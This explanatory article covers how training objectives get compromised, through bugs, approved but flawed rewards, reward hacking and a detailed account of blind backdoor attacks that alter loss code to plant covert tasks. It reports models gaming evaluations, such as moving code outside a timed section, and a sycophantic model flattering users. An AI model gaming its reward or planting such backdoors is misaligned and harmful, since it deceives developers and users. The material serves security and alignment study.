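# Compromise of the training objective in machine learning: altered loss functions, hidden bias, data leakage and verification

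## What a training objective is and how it shapes a model

A training objective, or loss function, is the formula that scores a machine-learning model's errors during training. Training software repeatedly adjusts the model to lower that score. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, the score is usually a reward, and the software adjusts the model to raise it instead. The finished model's behaviour comes from the combination of its design, the data and the objective, and nobody writes it by hand.

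An objective compromise is an unauthorised change that makes training optimise something other than what the people responsible for the model approved. It is a security problem because the objective is implemented in software, and someone who can edit that software can change the model without touching the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, demonstrated this on image and text models by altering only the code that computes the loss. The resulting models had hidden behaviour but did their ordinary task about as well as before.

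### One pass of the training loop

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation combines an input with the weights to produce a prediction. Training changes the weights and normally leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for a widely used training library, shows the process on a small scale. Its data are 60,000 little pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture enters as 784 pixel values, ten scores come out (one per category), and in between sit about 670,000 weights. The software takes the pictures in batches of 64, and for each batch it does the following:

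1. It runs the network on the batch and gets predictions.
2. It compares the predictions with the correct labels and computes one number, the loss.
3. It works backwards from the loss to the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little.
4. The optimiser, the part of the software that changes weights, moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate fixes how far.
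5. It resets the gradients to zero, since PyTorch would otherwise add the next batch's gradients to the old ones.

One trip through all the pictures, called an epoch, takes 938 such passes. In the tutorial's printed run, the loss falls from about 2.30 to about 0.77 over ten epochs, and accuracy on separate test pictures rises from 43.1% after the first epoch to 70.3% after the tenth. The accuracy figure only informs the developer, and the optimiser never uses it. The correct labels affect the weights only through the loss, so if someone swaps the formula in step 2, the other steps run as before but train a different model.

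The loss in this run is cross-entropy, the usual choice for sorting things into categories. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct category, averaged over the examples. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten categories has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and the run began there. A model that gave every correct category a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

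### An example with a single weight

Take a model that consists of one number, θ, and that predicts θ every time. The data hold two outcomes, 10 and 20. Under mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, the loss is

L(θ) = ½[(θ − 10)² + (θ − 20)²]

and its gradient is 2θ − 30. The gradient is zero at θ = 15, so that is the minimum. The loss there is still 25, because one number cannot match two different outcomes.

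Suppose training starts at θ = 12, where the loss is 34 and the gradient is −6, so raising θ would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the optimiser subtracts 0.1 × (−6) and θ moves to 12.6. The next two steps take θ to 13.08 and 13.46, each closing a fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum at 15. With a learning rate of 1, θ would alternate between 12 and 18 indefinitely and never reach it.

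Many objectives also include a regularisation term, which depends only on the model's weights, not on its predictions. Developers usually add one to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data too closely. *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the objective J = L + s, where L is the prediction loss and s penalises large weights. The term s is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and the developer chooses λ.

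In the one-weight model, s is (λ/2)θ². With λ = 1, a large value for such a small example, the minimum moves from 15 to 10, although the data are still 10 and 20 and the optimiser is the same. At θ = 12, the new term adds +12 to the original gradient of −6, giving a total of +6. The next step therefore lowers θ to 11.4, whereas without the extra term it would have raised θ to 12.6.

The same arithmetic applies to any loss that is a sum of terms, whatever each term is for. The gradient of the sum is the sum of the gradients, and an ordinary optimiser uses only that total. Here the total is +6, which does not show that one part came from the data and another from a penalty somebody added.

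Real networks differ from the example mainly in size. One could estimate the gradient by changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network, but for the clothing classifier this would take some 670,000 extra runs per batch. Backpropagation avoids this by applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back towards the inputs, which gives the derivative for every weight in one backward pass. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes learning by backpropagation as a search for the minimum of an objective function, using gradient descent on the weights. The weights that training moves towards therefore depend on the objective.

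### Where the objective sits in a language model

Developers usually train a large language model in several stages, and the objective changes from stage to stage.

In the longest stage, pretraining, the model reads text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the cross-entropy for the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. This loss measures how well the model predicts text, so it favors truth or helpfulness only to the extent that the text is true or helpful. Learning to predict a false sentence that is common in the data lowers the loss just as learning to predict a true one does.

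To bring in what people want, developers often collect human preferences. People see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers then train a second network, a reward model, to give each answer a score r. A common loss for this is

−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is about 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction people chose.

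The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which acts much like a regularisation term. Because this process involves two objectives, one for each model, a change to the loss that trained the reward model would carry over into the language model even if the code for the later stage stayed the same.

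For some tasks, a program can score the model's output. In mathematics, it can compare the final answer with a known one. In coding, it can run the model's code against a set of tests and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The scoring program is then part of the objective, so any gaps in it are also gaps in the objective. If the tests cover only three inputs, for example, code that hard-codes the three expected outputs earns the full reward. This flaw can come from poor design alone, without any tampering.

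### The formula, the code and the number

People use the word "objective" for the formula in a paper or design document, for the loss code (the part of the training software that computes the objective), and for the value that code produces during a run. These three can differ in several ways, most of them innocent.

Multiplying the loss by a constant is the mildest change. *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch*, a section of Dive into Deep Learning, puts an extra factor of ½ in front of the mean squared error to cancel the 2 from the derivative, and the book remarks that this makes no real difference. The minimum does stay in the same place, but in the one-weight example the gradient at θ = 12 becomes −3, so the same learning rate takes θ to 12.3 instead of 12.6. A developer who adds the ½ has to double the learning rate to get the same run.

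Programmers also rewrite formulas so that computers can evaluate them safely. The textbook calculation of cross-entropy exponentiates the scores, turns them into probabilities and takes a logarithm, but large scores make the exponentials overflow. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* therefore replaces its first version with a "shifted log-sum-exp" computed directly from the raw scores. The two versions are mathematically equivalent but look different, so a reviewer who searches the code for the published formula may not find it.

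The gap between the described loss and the actual one can be larger when the description is vague. Suppose a batch holds one text of 10 tokens with an average loss of 4, and another of 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. Averaging over all the tokens gives 2.2. Averaging within each text and then across the two texts gives 3.0, and each token of the short text counts nine times as much as a token of the long one. Both methods can accurately be described as "mean cross-entropy", but they train the model differently.

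The loss code can also be hard to locate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular PyTorch code collections and found many separate loss computations in each, written for particular image and language tasks. Fairseq and fast.ai kept these in separate modules, while transformers computed the loss inside each model's prediction code. The collections' automated tests checked the shape of the loss, meaning whether it was a single number or a list of a certain length, but never its value. This was the situation in 2020 and may have improved since.

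Such tests are thin because the right loss value is hard to state in advance. In the last epoch of the PyTorch tutorial, the printed loss is 0.84, then 0.90, 0.67 and 0.86 at intervals of a hundred batches, because the batches contain different pictures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that results on graphics processors, the chips that do most training, vary with the hardware and with randomness in the operating system. A developer can still test loss code on a fixed, tiny input, as with 10 and 20 above, but cannot easily tell from a loss of 0.86 in the middle of a run whether the declared formula produced it.

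### The computational graph

The computational graph records the operations that lead from inputs and weights to the loss value, which makes it more informative than either the code or the value alone. Backpropagation follows the graph in reverse to compute the gradient.

The graph for the one-weight model starts at θ and splits into two branches. One subtracts 10 and squares the result, and the other subtracts 20 and squares the result. The graph then adds the two squares and halves the sum. At θ = 12, the backward pass gives +2 along the first branch and −8 along the second, which add up to the −6 found earlier. Adding the regularisation term would add a third branch. Because changes to the loss can show up in the graph like this, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing a run's graph with a trusted copy.

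A graph describes only one pass through the program. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, which documents how the library computes gradients, explains that the software rebuilds the graph from scratch at every iteration, so "what you run is what you differentiate." If the loss code adds a term only when some condition holds, the term appears in the graph only on passes where the condition held. Baydin and colleagues make the same point about automatic differentiation in general. It needs only the numerical operations that took place, regardless of which path through the code led to them.

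The printed loss can also include quantities that are not in the graph. PyTorch lets a programmer switch off recording for a stretch of code, which saves memory and has many ordinary uses. A quantity computed that way and then added to the loss acts as a constant. Adding 100 to the one-weight loss like this changes the printed value from 34 to 134, but the gradient stays at −6. Training continues exactly as before because the gradient, not the loss value, moves the weights. The loss value and the gradient are therefore different pieces of evidence about a run.

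In common reinforcement learning methods, the reward is a precomputed number that scales the gradient, and the program that computes it is not part of the computation graph. Someone could therefore change what earns a reward without changing any operation recorded in the graph.

### Integrity

When someone changes a training objective without permission, it loses what information security calls integrity. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) lists integrity as one of the field's three pillars, along with confidentiality and availability. The *integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collects more than a dozen definitions. Several describe data that nobody has altered "in an unauthorized manner" since it was created, transmitted or stored. A few older ones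 also rule out accidental changes, which would include a programmer's mistake in the loss code. The narrower sense, freedom from unauthorised change, is the one that matters for compromise.

Integrity in this sense is separate from quality. The coding reward with three test inputs is poor, but it has full integrity if the people in charge approved it. An engineer who quietly corrects it without their approval has broken its integrity, though the change probably improves the model. Similarly, the penalty that moved θ from 15 to 10 is ordinary regularisation if the approved design included it with λ = 1. If someone secretly added it after the design was approved, the objective would be compromised, even though the formula, the gradient and the trained model would be identical.

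## When an objective counts as compromised

The secretly added penalty in the last example meets the two conditions that define an objective compromise:

1. The function that training optimises differs from the declared objective, which is the one that the people responsible for the model approved and believe is in use.
2. Nobody entitled to approve the difference did so.

A difference counts under the first condition only if it can lead training to a different model. An equivalent rewrite of the formula does not count, and neither does a rescaled loss with the learning rate adjusted to match. Sometimes the declaration is too vague to establish whether there is a difference. If a design document specifies only "mean cross-entropy", both of the averages described earlier fit, and the team hasn't declared which one it wants.

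Under the second condition, permission to edit a file does not count as approval of a new objective. If an engineer is allowed to reorganise the loss code and a colleague reviews the edit, but neither notices that it changes what the code computes, then nobody has approved that change.

A programming mistake can therefore satisfy both conditions, although people who call a system compromised usually have an intruder in mind. Adding intent as a third condition would exclude mistakes. The published accidents are useful for testing that idea, and they also show how large an effect a small change to a formula can have.

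### A reversed sign

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2, an early language model, continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. The declared reward for a continuation y of a passage x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The second term is the usual penalty for drift from the original model, which kept the text coherent.

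During a reorganisation of the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because the penalty for abandoning natural language would turn into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled for that term. Going by the researchers' description, the run in effect maximised

−r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

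In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the best possible model under the declared reward assigns each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) times e^(r/β). Reversing the sign of r changes the factor to e^(−r/β). Suppose β is 1 and two continuations were equally probable under the original model, but one scores +1 and the other −1. The declared reward makes the first about 7.4 times as likely as the second, and the altered reward reverses that ratio, though both continuations are still fluent English.

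The human labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the assembly line, would have allowed a labeller to stop the run.

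### The wrong denominator

The reversed sign was obvious to anyone who read the output, but an error in the way widely used libraries averaged the loss was much harder to see.

Developers often want a larger batch than their hardware can hold in memory. With gradient accumulation, the software splits the batch into pieces, computes a gradient for each piece, adds the gradients up and only then changes the weights. Apart from rounding, the result should match that of one large batch. For a language model with G pieces, this means dividing the total loss by the total number of tokens:

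(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

where each L is the summed loss of one piece and each m is its number of tokens, not counting padding. The faulty code averaged the averages instead:

(1/G) × (L₁/m₁ + L₂/m₂ + … + L_G/m_G)

The two losses are equal when every piece has the same number of tokens, but generally not otherwise. If the 10-token text and the 90-token text from the earlier example are in separate pieces, the correct loss is 2.2 and the faulty one is 3.0.

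Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the error in its transformers library to the default loss functions in the model code, which the training software used for convenience. These functions averaged the loss over the tokens of a single piece of the batch. The company admits that the issue had been there "for some time".

Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a developer called Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Training runs that should have matched had different losses. Daniel and Michael, who make the training software Unsloth, reproduced this by splitting batches of 16 texts in several ways. More precise arithmetic did not close the gap, although some people had blamed rounding. The loss curves coincided when they removed the denominator, which showed that the denominator was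 at fault. Hugging Face then shipped a fix within a day.

It is less clear how much harm the error did. Daniel and Michael trained small sets of add-on weights and measured how far each ended up from a set trained on the full batch. The distance rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as they split the batch more finely, compared with 0.0068 from rounding alone. The error therefore changed the weights, but these figures don't measure whether the resulting models gave worse answers.

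They also argue that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but their proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. Swapping the two averages in the example, so that the short text has 2 and the long one 4, gives a faulty loss of 3.0 and a correct loss of 3.8.

This error met both conditions for a team that had declared a per-token average. If a team had instead declared "the library's default loss", it got what it declared, though it did not understand what that was. A different denominator can also be a deliberate choice. For example, Fireworks AI, which offers model training as a service, lets customers divide accumulated gradients by the number of tokens or the number of sequences.

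### Longer wrong answers

Division by length causes a different problem in reinforcement learning. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The software samples several answers to the same question and scores them. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

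Leaving out a cap on the size of updates, an answer with advantage A and n tokens contributes

(1/n) × Σₜ A × (pₜ / qₜ)

to the objective, where pₜ is the probability that the model now gives token t and qₜ is the probability it gave when it produced the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to the 1/n. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1. At the start of an update, when p and q are equal, every token of a 100-token answer carries a weight of −0.01, while every token of a 1,000-token answer carries only −0.001. A wrong answer can therefore dilute its penalty by running on. For correct answers the effect goes the other way and favours brevity.

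This mattered because researchers had often taken answers growing longer during training as a sign that models were learning to reason. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with a modified version, Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even as improvement in the reward slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, they grew less, and wrong answers on the test problems became much shorter. But Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length, so this comparison alone can't show how much the length term contributed.

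*RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a related training method and finds that the one trained on both right and wrong answers produces longer outputs than the one trained only on right answers, as the formula implies. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias does less harm in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step, than in a similar method called GSPO. The direction of the bias follows from the formula, but its size seems to depend on the method and the data.

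GRPO with this term is not compromised, because the term is in the published formula. Anyone who approved GRPO also approved the term, even if they didn't think through its effect.

In open-source versions of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, the code did not match the formula. The PPO formula that Liu and colleagues use does not divide by response length, but all five implementations they checked did. The mismatch was older than GRPO, which appeared in February 2024, so it lasted for at least a year before their March 2025 paper. They guess that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it only rescales the loss.

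### Scoring the wrong text

A reward can also be compromised if it is computed from the wrong inputs. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers who want to monitor that reasoning try to exclude it when computing the reward, since training on it could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of informative reasoning.

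Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it. Graders in some of OpenAI's training runs also had access to reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitoring.

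Errors like these meet the first condition because the reward depends on something the declared objective leaves out, even if the scoring formula is exactly as approved.

### Whether intent should matter

Intent could reasonably be a third condition. The response to an attack has to go further than the response to a bug, because a saboteur may still have access to the system and may have altered other things. Saboteurs can also choose changes that ordinary tests will miss, such as adding a covert task that leaves the main task intact. And if every bug in a loss function counts as a compromise, a great many training runs were compromised, including any that used those five implementations in the belief that they followed the PPO formula.

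The definition of a compromised objective doesn't include intent. Someone who finds a reversed sign in the loss code usually can't tell from the code whether it was a mistake or sabotage. If the definition required intent, the team would have to investigate motives before it could say whether the objective was compromised. The model would be the same either way, and so would the comparison between the declared function and the one that ran.

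It seems better to leave intent out of the definition and to use "tampering" for deliberate changes. This gives "unauthorised" a broader meaning than most people in security would, but it separates whether the objective was changed, which engineers can answer by inspecting a training run, from whether someone meant to change it, which needs evidence about people. The accidents also give some idea of how hard tampering would be to spot. The averaging error survived for about three years after it was first discovered, although nobody was trying to hide it.

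### Objectives that somebody approved

An objective can be bad without being compromised. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

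Adding a second reward can change which answers training favours, even if the main reward is unchanged and keeps most of the weight. In an invented example, the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. The main reward alone favours the frank answer. If the ratings get 30% of the weight and the main reward gets the rest, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours flattery.

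OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because its evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Neither condition for a compromise holds, however, because the people who made the decision were entitled to make it and had chosen to add the reward.

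The second example comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to make frequent use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the assistant, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

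OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher. Developers had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. Model outputs containing the creatures had also ended up in later training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and showed the same tendency.

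Approving an objective has to mean approving the function itself, including properties that nobody has discovered yet. If approval required knowing all the consequences of an objective, nobody could ever approve one. The objective that rewarded goblins can therefore count as approved, even though nobody at OpenAI had meant to reward them.

It would be different if the reward's designer had known about the goblins and hidden them from the people who approved the reward. Approval obtained by deception shouldn't cover what the deception concealed. So intent is not a separate condition, but it can still matter to whether someone really gave approval.

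### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, nobody has altered the objective, but the model scores well on it in a way its developers did not want. A simple example is code that passes three tests by hard-coding the three answers.

Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model to summarise texts. Their labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the model learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, so it was not simply cheating, but the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick substitute for checking accuracy.

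*Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a more blatant example from a test of how much the model could speed up some training code. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, which raised its score without making the code any faster. This happened in an evaluation, but a training reward with the same flaw would reinforce the behavior.

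A model can also learn something unintended without exploiting a gap in its objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. It still earned its reward as intended, so the problem would have shown up only if the coin had been moved.

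In all of these cases the scoring function stayed as declared. If a model with access to its training files rewrote the tests, or the program that counts how many it passed, training would be optimising a function that nobody had approved. That would count as a compromised objective whether or not the model had intentions.

### A secret order from the top

The definition is hardest to apply when the person behind the change runs the company. Suppose the head of a company secretly tells an engineer to add a term to the loss function used to train the company's assistant. The declared objective is L, but the training run minimises L + λF, where F is lower when an answer favours the company. The function has changed, but it is unclear whether the order counts as approval.

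A company's leader may decide what it builds, but that authority usually comes with procedures. If the company requires a review before anyone changes a training objective, a leader who orders a change without that review is acting without the company's approval.

Asking for the engineers' approval instead doesn't work well. If one engineer's consent were enough, a rogue employee could approve their own tampering. If every engineer had to consent, any one of them could block a change that the company had openly and properly decided on.

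Users may have the most at stake, but they rarely see a loss function, let alone approve it. If the definition required their consent, almost every commercial model would count as compromised. Users can reasonably demand that the company not mislead them. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI conceded that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes. That was a failure to inform users, but the reward had still been approved.

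In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. This covers a secret change even if the leader had the authority to order it. They worry in particular about "secret loyalties", where a model works persistently for an attacker's interests, though they think current models lack the abilities needed for the sophisticated version. Secrecy alone is too broad a test, because companies keep many ordinary training details from competitors and the public without compromising anything.

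Therefore, only the firm's approval should count, provided it followed the firm's own procedure and the people responsible for checking the model know about the change. By this standard, the secret order compromises the objective because the reviewers still believe that the run minimises L. If the leader had got the extra term approved in an open internal review, the declared objective would have become L + λF, and training would have produced the same biased model from an uncompromised objective. The company would still be deceiving users if it told them that its assistant was neutral.

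This standard gives little protection in a firm that has no review procedure or where one owner makes every decision. The leader of such a firm can change the declared objective at will, and staff who check the training run against the new version will find no mismatch.

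## How a second task can be added to the loss

An engineer with a secret order to train a model on L + λF could choose λ by trial and error, testing the model after each training run. An attacker who slips a change into a software library cannot do this, because other people will run the code later, on data the attacker never sees. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in a paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021 that this attacker can still give a model a second task.

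### What the attacker controls

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's scenario, the attacker changes only the loss code, leaving the victim's data, network design, optimiser and learning rate as they were. They call the attack "blind" because the attacker doesn't see the data, can't watch the training run and never gets the finished model. The attacker does know what the model is for, roughly what its inputs look like and which network designs the victim might use.

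Most teams combine open-source libraries, commercial modules and in-house code to train their models, and dozens of people may contribute to a single project. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) list six openings for an attacker: the code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative training and the model after deployment. They judge that attacks through the code require the least access to data and models and could affect the most victims. Their ranking doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a malicious change past a popular library's maintainers.

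The attacker wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model learns its main task, such as recognising objects in photos, and also a covert task, such as labelling every photo with a certain pixel pattern as a hen.

### The combined loss

At every step of training, the loss code has access to the network and to a batch of inputs with their correct labels. From these it can make extra examples. The altered code copies some inputs, inserts the trigger and replaces the correct labels with the attacker's. It computes the ordinary loss on the original examples and a covert loss on the altered ones, and returns

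ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_covert

where the weights α₀ and α₁ are at least zero and add up to 1. (These are weights on the two losses, not the network's own weights.) The rest of the training software treats ℓ like any other loss, so the victim's own optimiser follows the weighted sum of the two gradients and trains the network on both tasks. The attacker can also add a third term that makes the backdoor harder for defences to find.

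Both tasks have to use the same outputs. A network that sorts photos into 1,000 categories can give only 1,000 answers, so the covert task must use some of them. In ordinary multi-task training, developers usually give each task its own output layer, which avoids this restriction.

The tasks also conflict, because a photo of a dog should get the label "dog", but the same photo with one pixel changed as a trigger should get "hen". A network can learn both rules as long as the trigger is rare in ordinary inputs. If every photo already contained the trigger, the two losses would be lowest for different labels on the same photo, and the network could not do well on both.

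### Why the weights are a problem

If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the covert task, and if α₁ is too large, performance on the main task drops and the victim may notice. The best balance depends on the data and the network, and the attacker knows neither in detail. It may also shift during training, in which case no fixed pair of weights would be ideal.

Ordinary machine learning has the same problem. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a weighted sum of losses makes sense only if some setting of the network works well for every task. When tasks compete, developers typically use a rule of thumb or run a compute-heavy search over possible weights, but a blind attacker can't run that search.

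Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore let the altered code choose the weights during training. They use the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to large neural networks. If g_main and g_covert are the gradients of the two losses, the algorithm finds the weights that minimise

‖α₀g_main + α₁g_covert‖²

subject to α₀ + α₁ = 1, with neither weight below zero. The double bars stand for length, so the algorithm looks for the shortest weighted average of the two gradients.

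Consider a network with only two adjustable numbers. Suppose the main task's gradient is (1, 0) and the covert task's is (0, 2). Then the weighted sum is (α₀, 2α₁), and because α₁ = 1 − α₀, its squared length is

α₀² + 4(1 − α₀)²

The weighted sum of the gradients is shortest when α₀ = 0.8 and α₁ = 0.2, which makes it (0.8, 0.4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the optimiser lowers the first number by 0.08 and the second by 0.04. The main loss and the covert loss then both fall by about 0.08 (1 × 0.08 and 2 × 0.04). With equal weights, the main loss would have fallen by about 0.05 and the covert loss by about 0.2.

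In that example, the gradients are at right angles, so any positive weights would lower both losses. The choice of weights matters more when the gradients conflict. If the covert gradient is (−2, 1) instead, equal weights give a sum of (−0.5, 0.5), and a step against it raises the main loss by about 0.05 while the covert loss falls by about 0.15. MGDA gives the main loss a weight of 0.7 and the covert loss 0.3. The sum is then (0.1, 0.3), and both losses fall by about 0.01, so the covert task improves more slowly but no longer raises the main loss.

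*MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), a paper on training language models for several goals at once, describes the shortest combination of the gradients as giving the direction that improves the least-improved objective as much as possible. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination can be zero, and no small step improves both losses.

MGDA also has weaknesses that matter to an attacker. *MGDA-Decoupled* notes that the standard version often gives too much weight to objectives with small gradients. Suppose the main task is nearly learned and its gradient has shrunk from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0), while the covert gradient is still (0, 2). The main task now gets a weight of about 0.998, and the covert task gets only about 0.002. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that programmers usually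 rescale the gradients before applying the algorithm.

The final compromise may also be a poor one. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a solution can be technically efficient, meaning that one task can improve only at another's expense, and still be unacceptable on a critical task. MGDA gives a blind attacker a reasonable way to set the weights, but only an experiment can show whether the victim's model will stay accurate.

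### The experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the altered loss on four kinds of model. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a model trained with the ordinary loss, and the figure after it is for one trained with the altered loss. For the fine-tuned object recognisers, the first figure is for the pretrained model before the attack.

| Main task | Trigger | Covert task | Main-task accuracy | Covert-task accuracy |
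|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | Toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
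| Read two-digit numbers | Two pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | Add: 10% → 95%; multiply: 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | A director's name | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object recognisers used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photos in 1,000 categories, and a standard image network called ResNet18. One model was trained from scratch for 90 epochs. The others started from a pretrained network and were trained for only five more, as a company might do to update a model it already uses. For the toy trigger, the altered code drew green and yellow rectangles on the training photos to imitate an Android figure. The researchers then tested the trigger with photos they took in a zoo. Someone could set off this backdoor by placing an object in front of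 a camera, without altering the digital image.

Giving a single fixed answer is about the simplest covert task, so the 99% is less surprising than the main accuracy, which fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. A developer who checked the model on ordinary photos would have little reason to suspect anything.

The digit reader had a harder covert task. Each of its 60,000 images showed two handwritten digits, which the model had to read as a number. With one trigger it had to add the digits instead, and with another it had to multiply them. For an image of 73, the right answer was 73 normally, 10 with the addition trigger and 21 with the multiplication trigger. The altered code could compute the covert labels from the correct ones, because each correct label contains both digits.

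Without the attack, the model's output matched the sum of the digits on about 10% of the addition tests, because the images included the numbers 0 to 9, written with a leading zero, and the digits of 07 add up to 7. The rise to 95% shows that the attacked model had learned to compute a different function of the image rather than to give one planted answer.

Counting faces is fairly harmless and can show how busy a room is. The researchers trained a model to do this on 22,424 photos from a dataset of 2,356 people. The model had five possible answers, from "1" to "5 or more". When one particular pixel was off, the covert task reused these answers as codes. Four of them each stood for a chosen person, and the fifth meant that none of the four was in the photo. An attacker who could see only the published head counts could then learn which of the four had been in the room.

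The covert accuracy was 62%, much lower than in the other experiments but far above the ordinary counter's 4%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider it high because ResNet18 was not designed to identify people and more than 22,000 of the training photos showed none of the four people. To offset that imbalance, the altered code gave the rare labels more weight in the covert loss.

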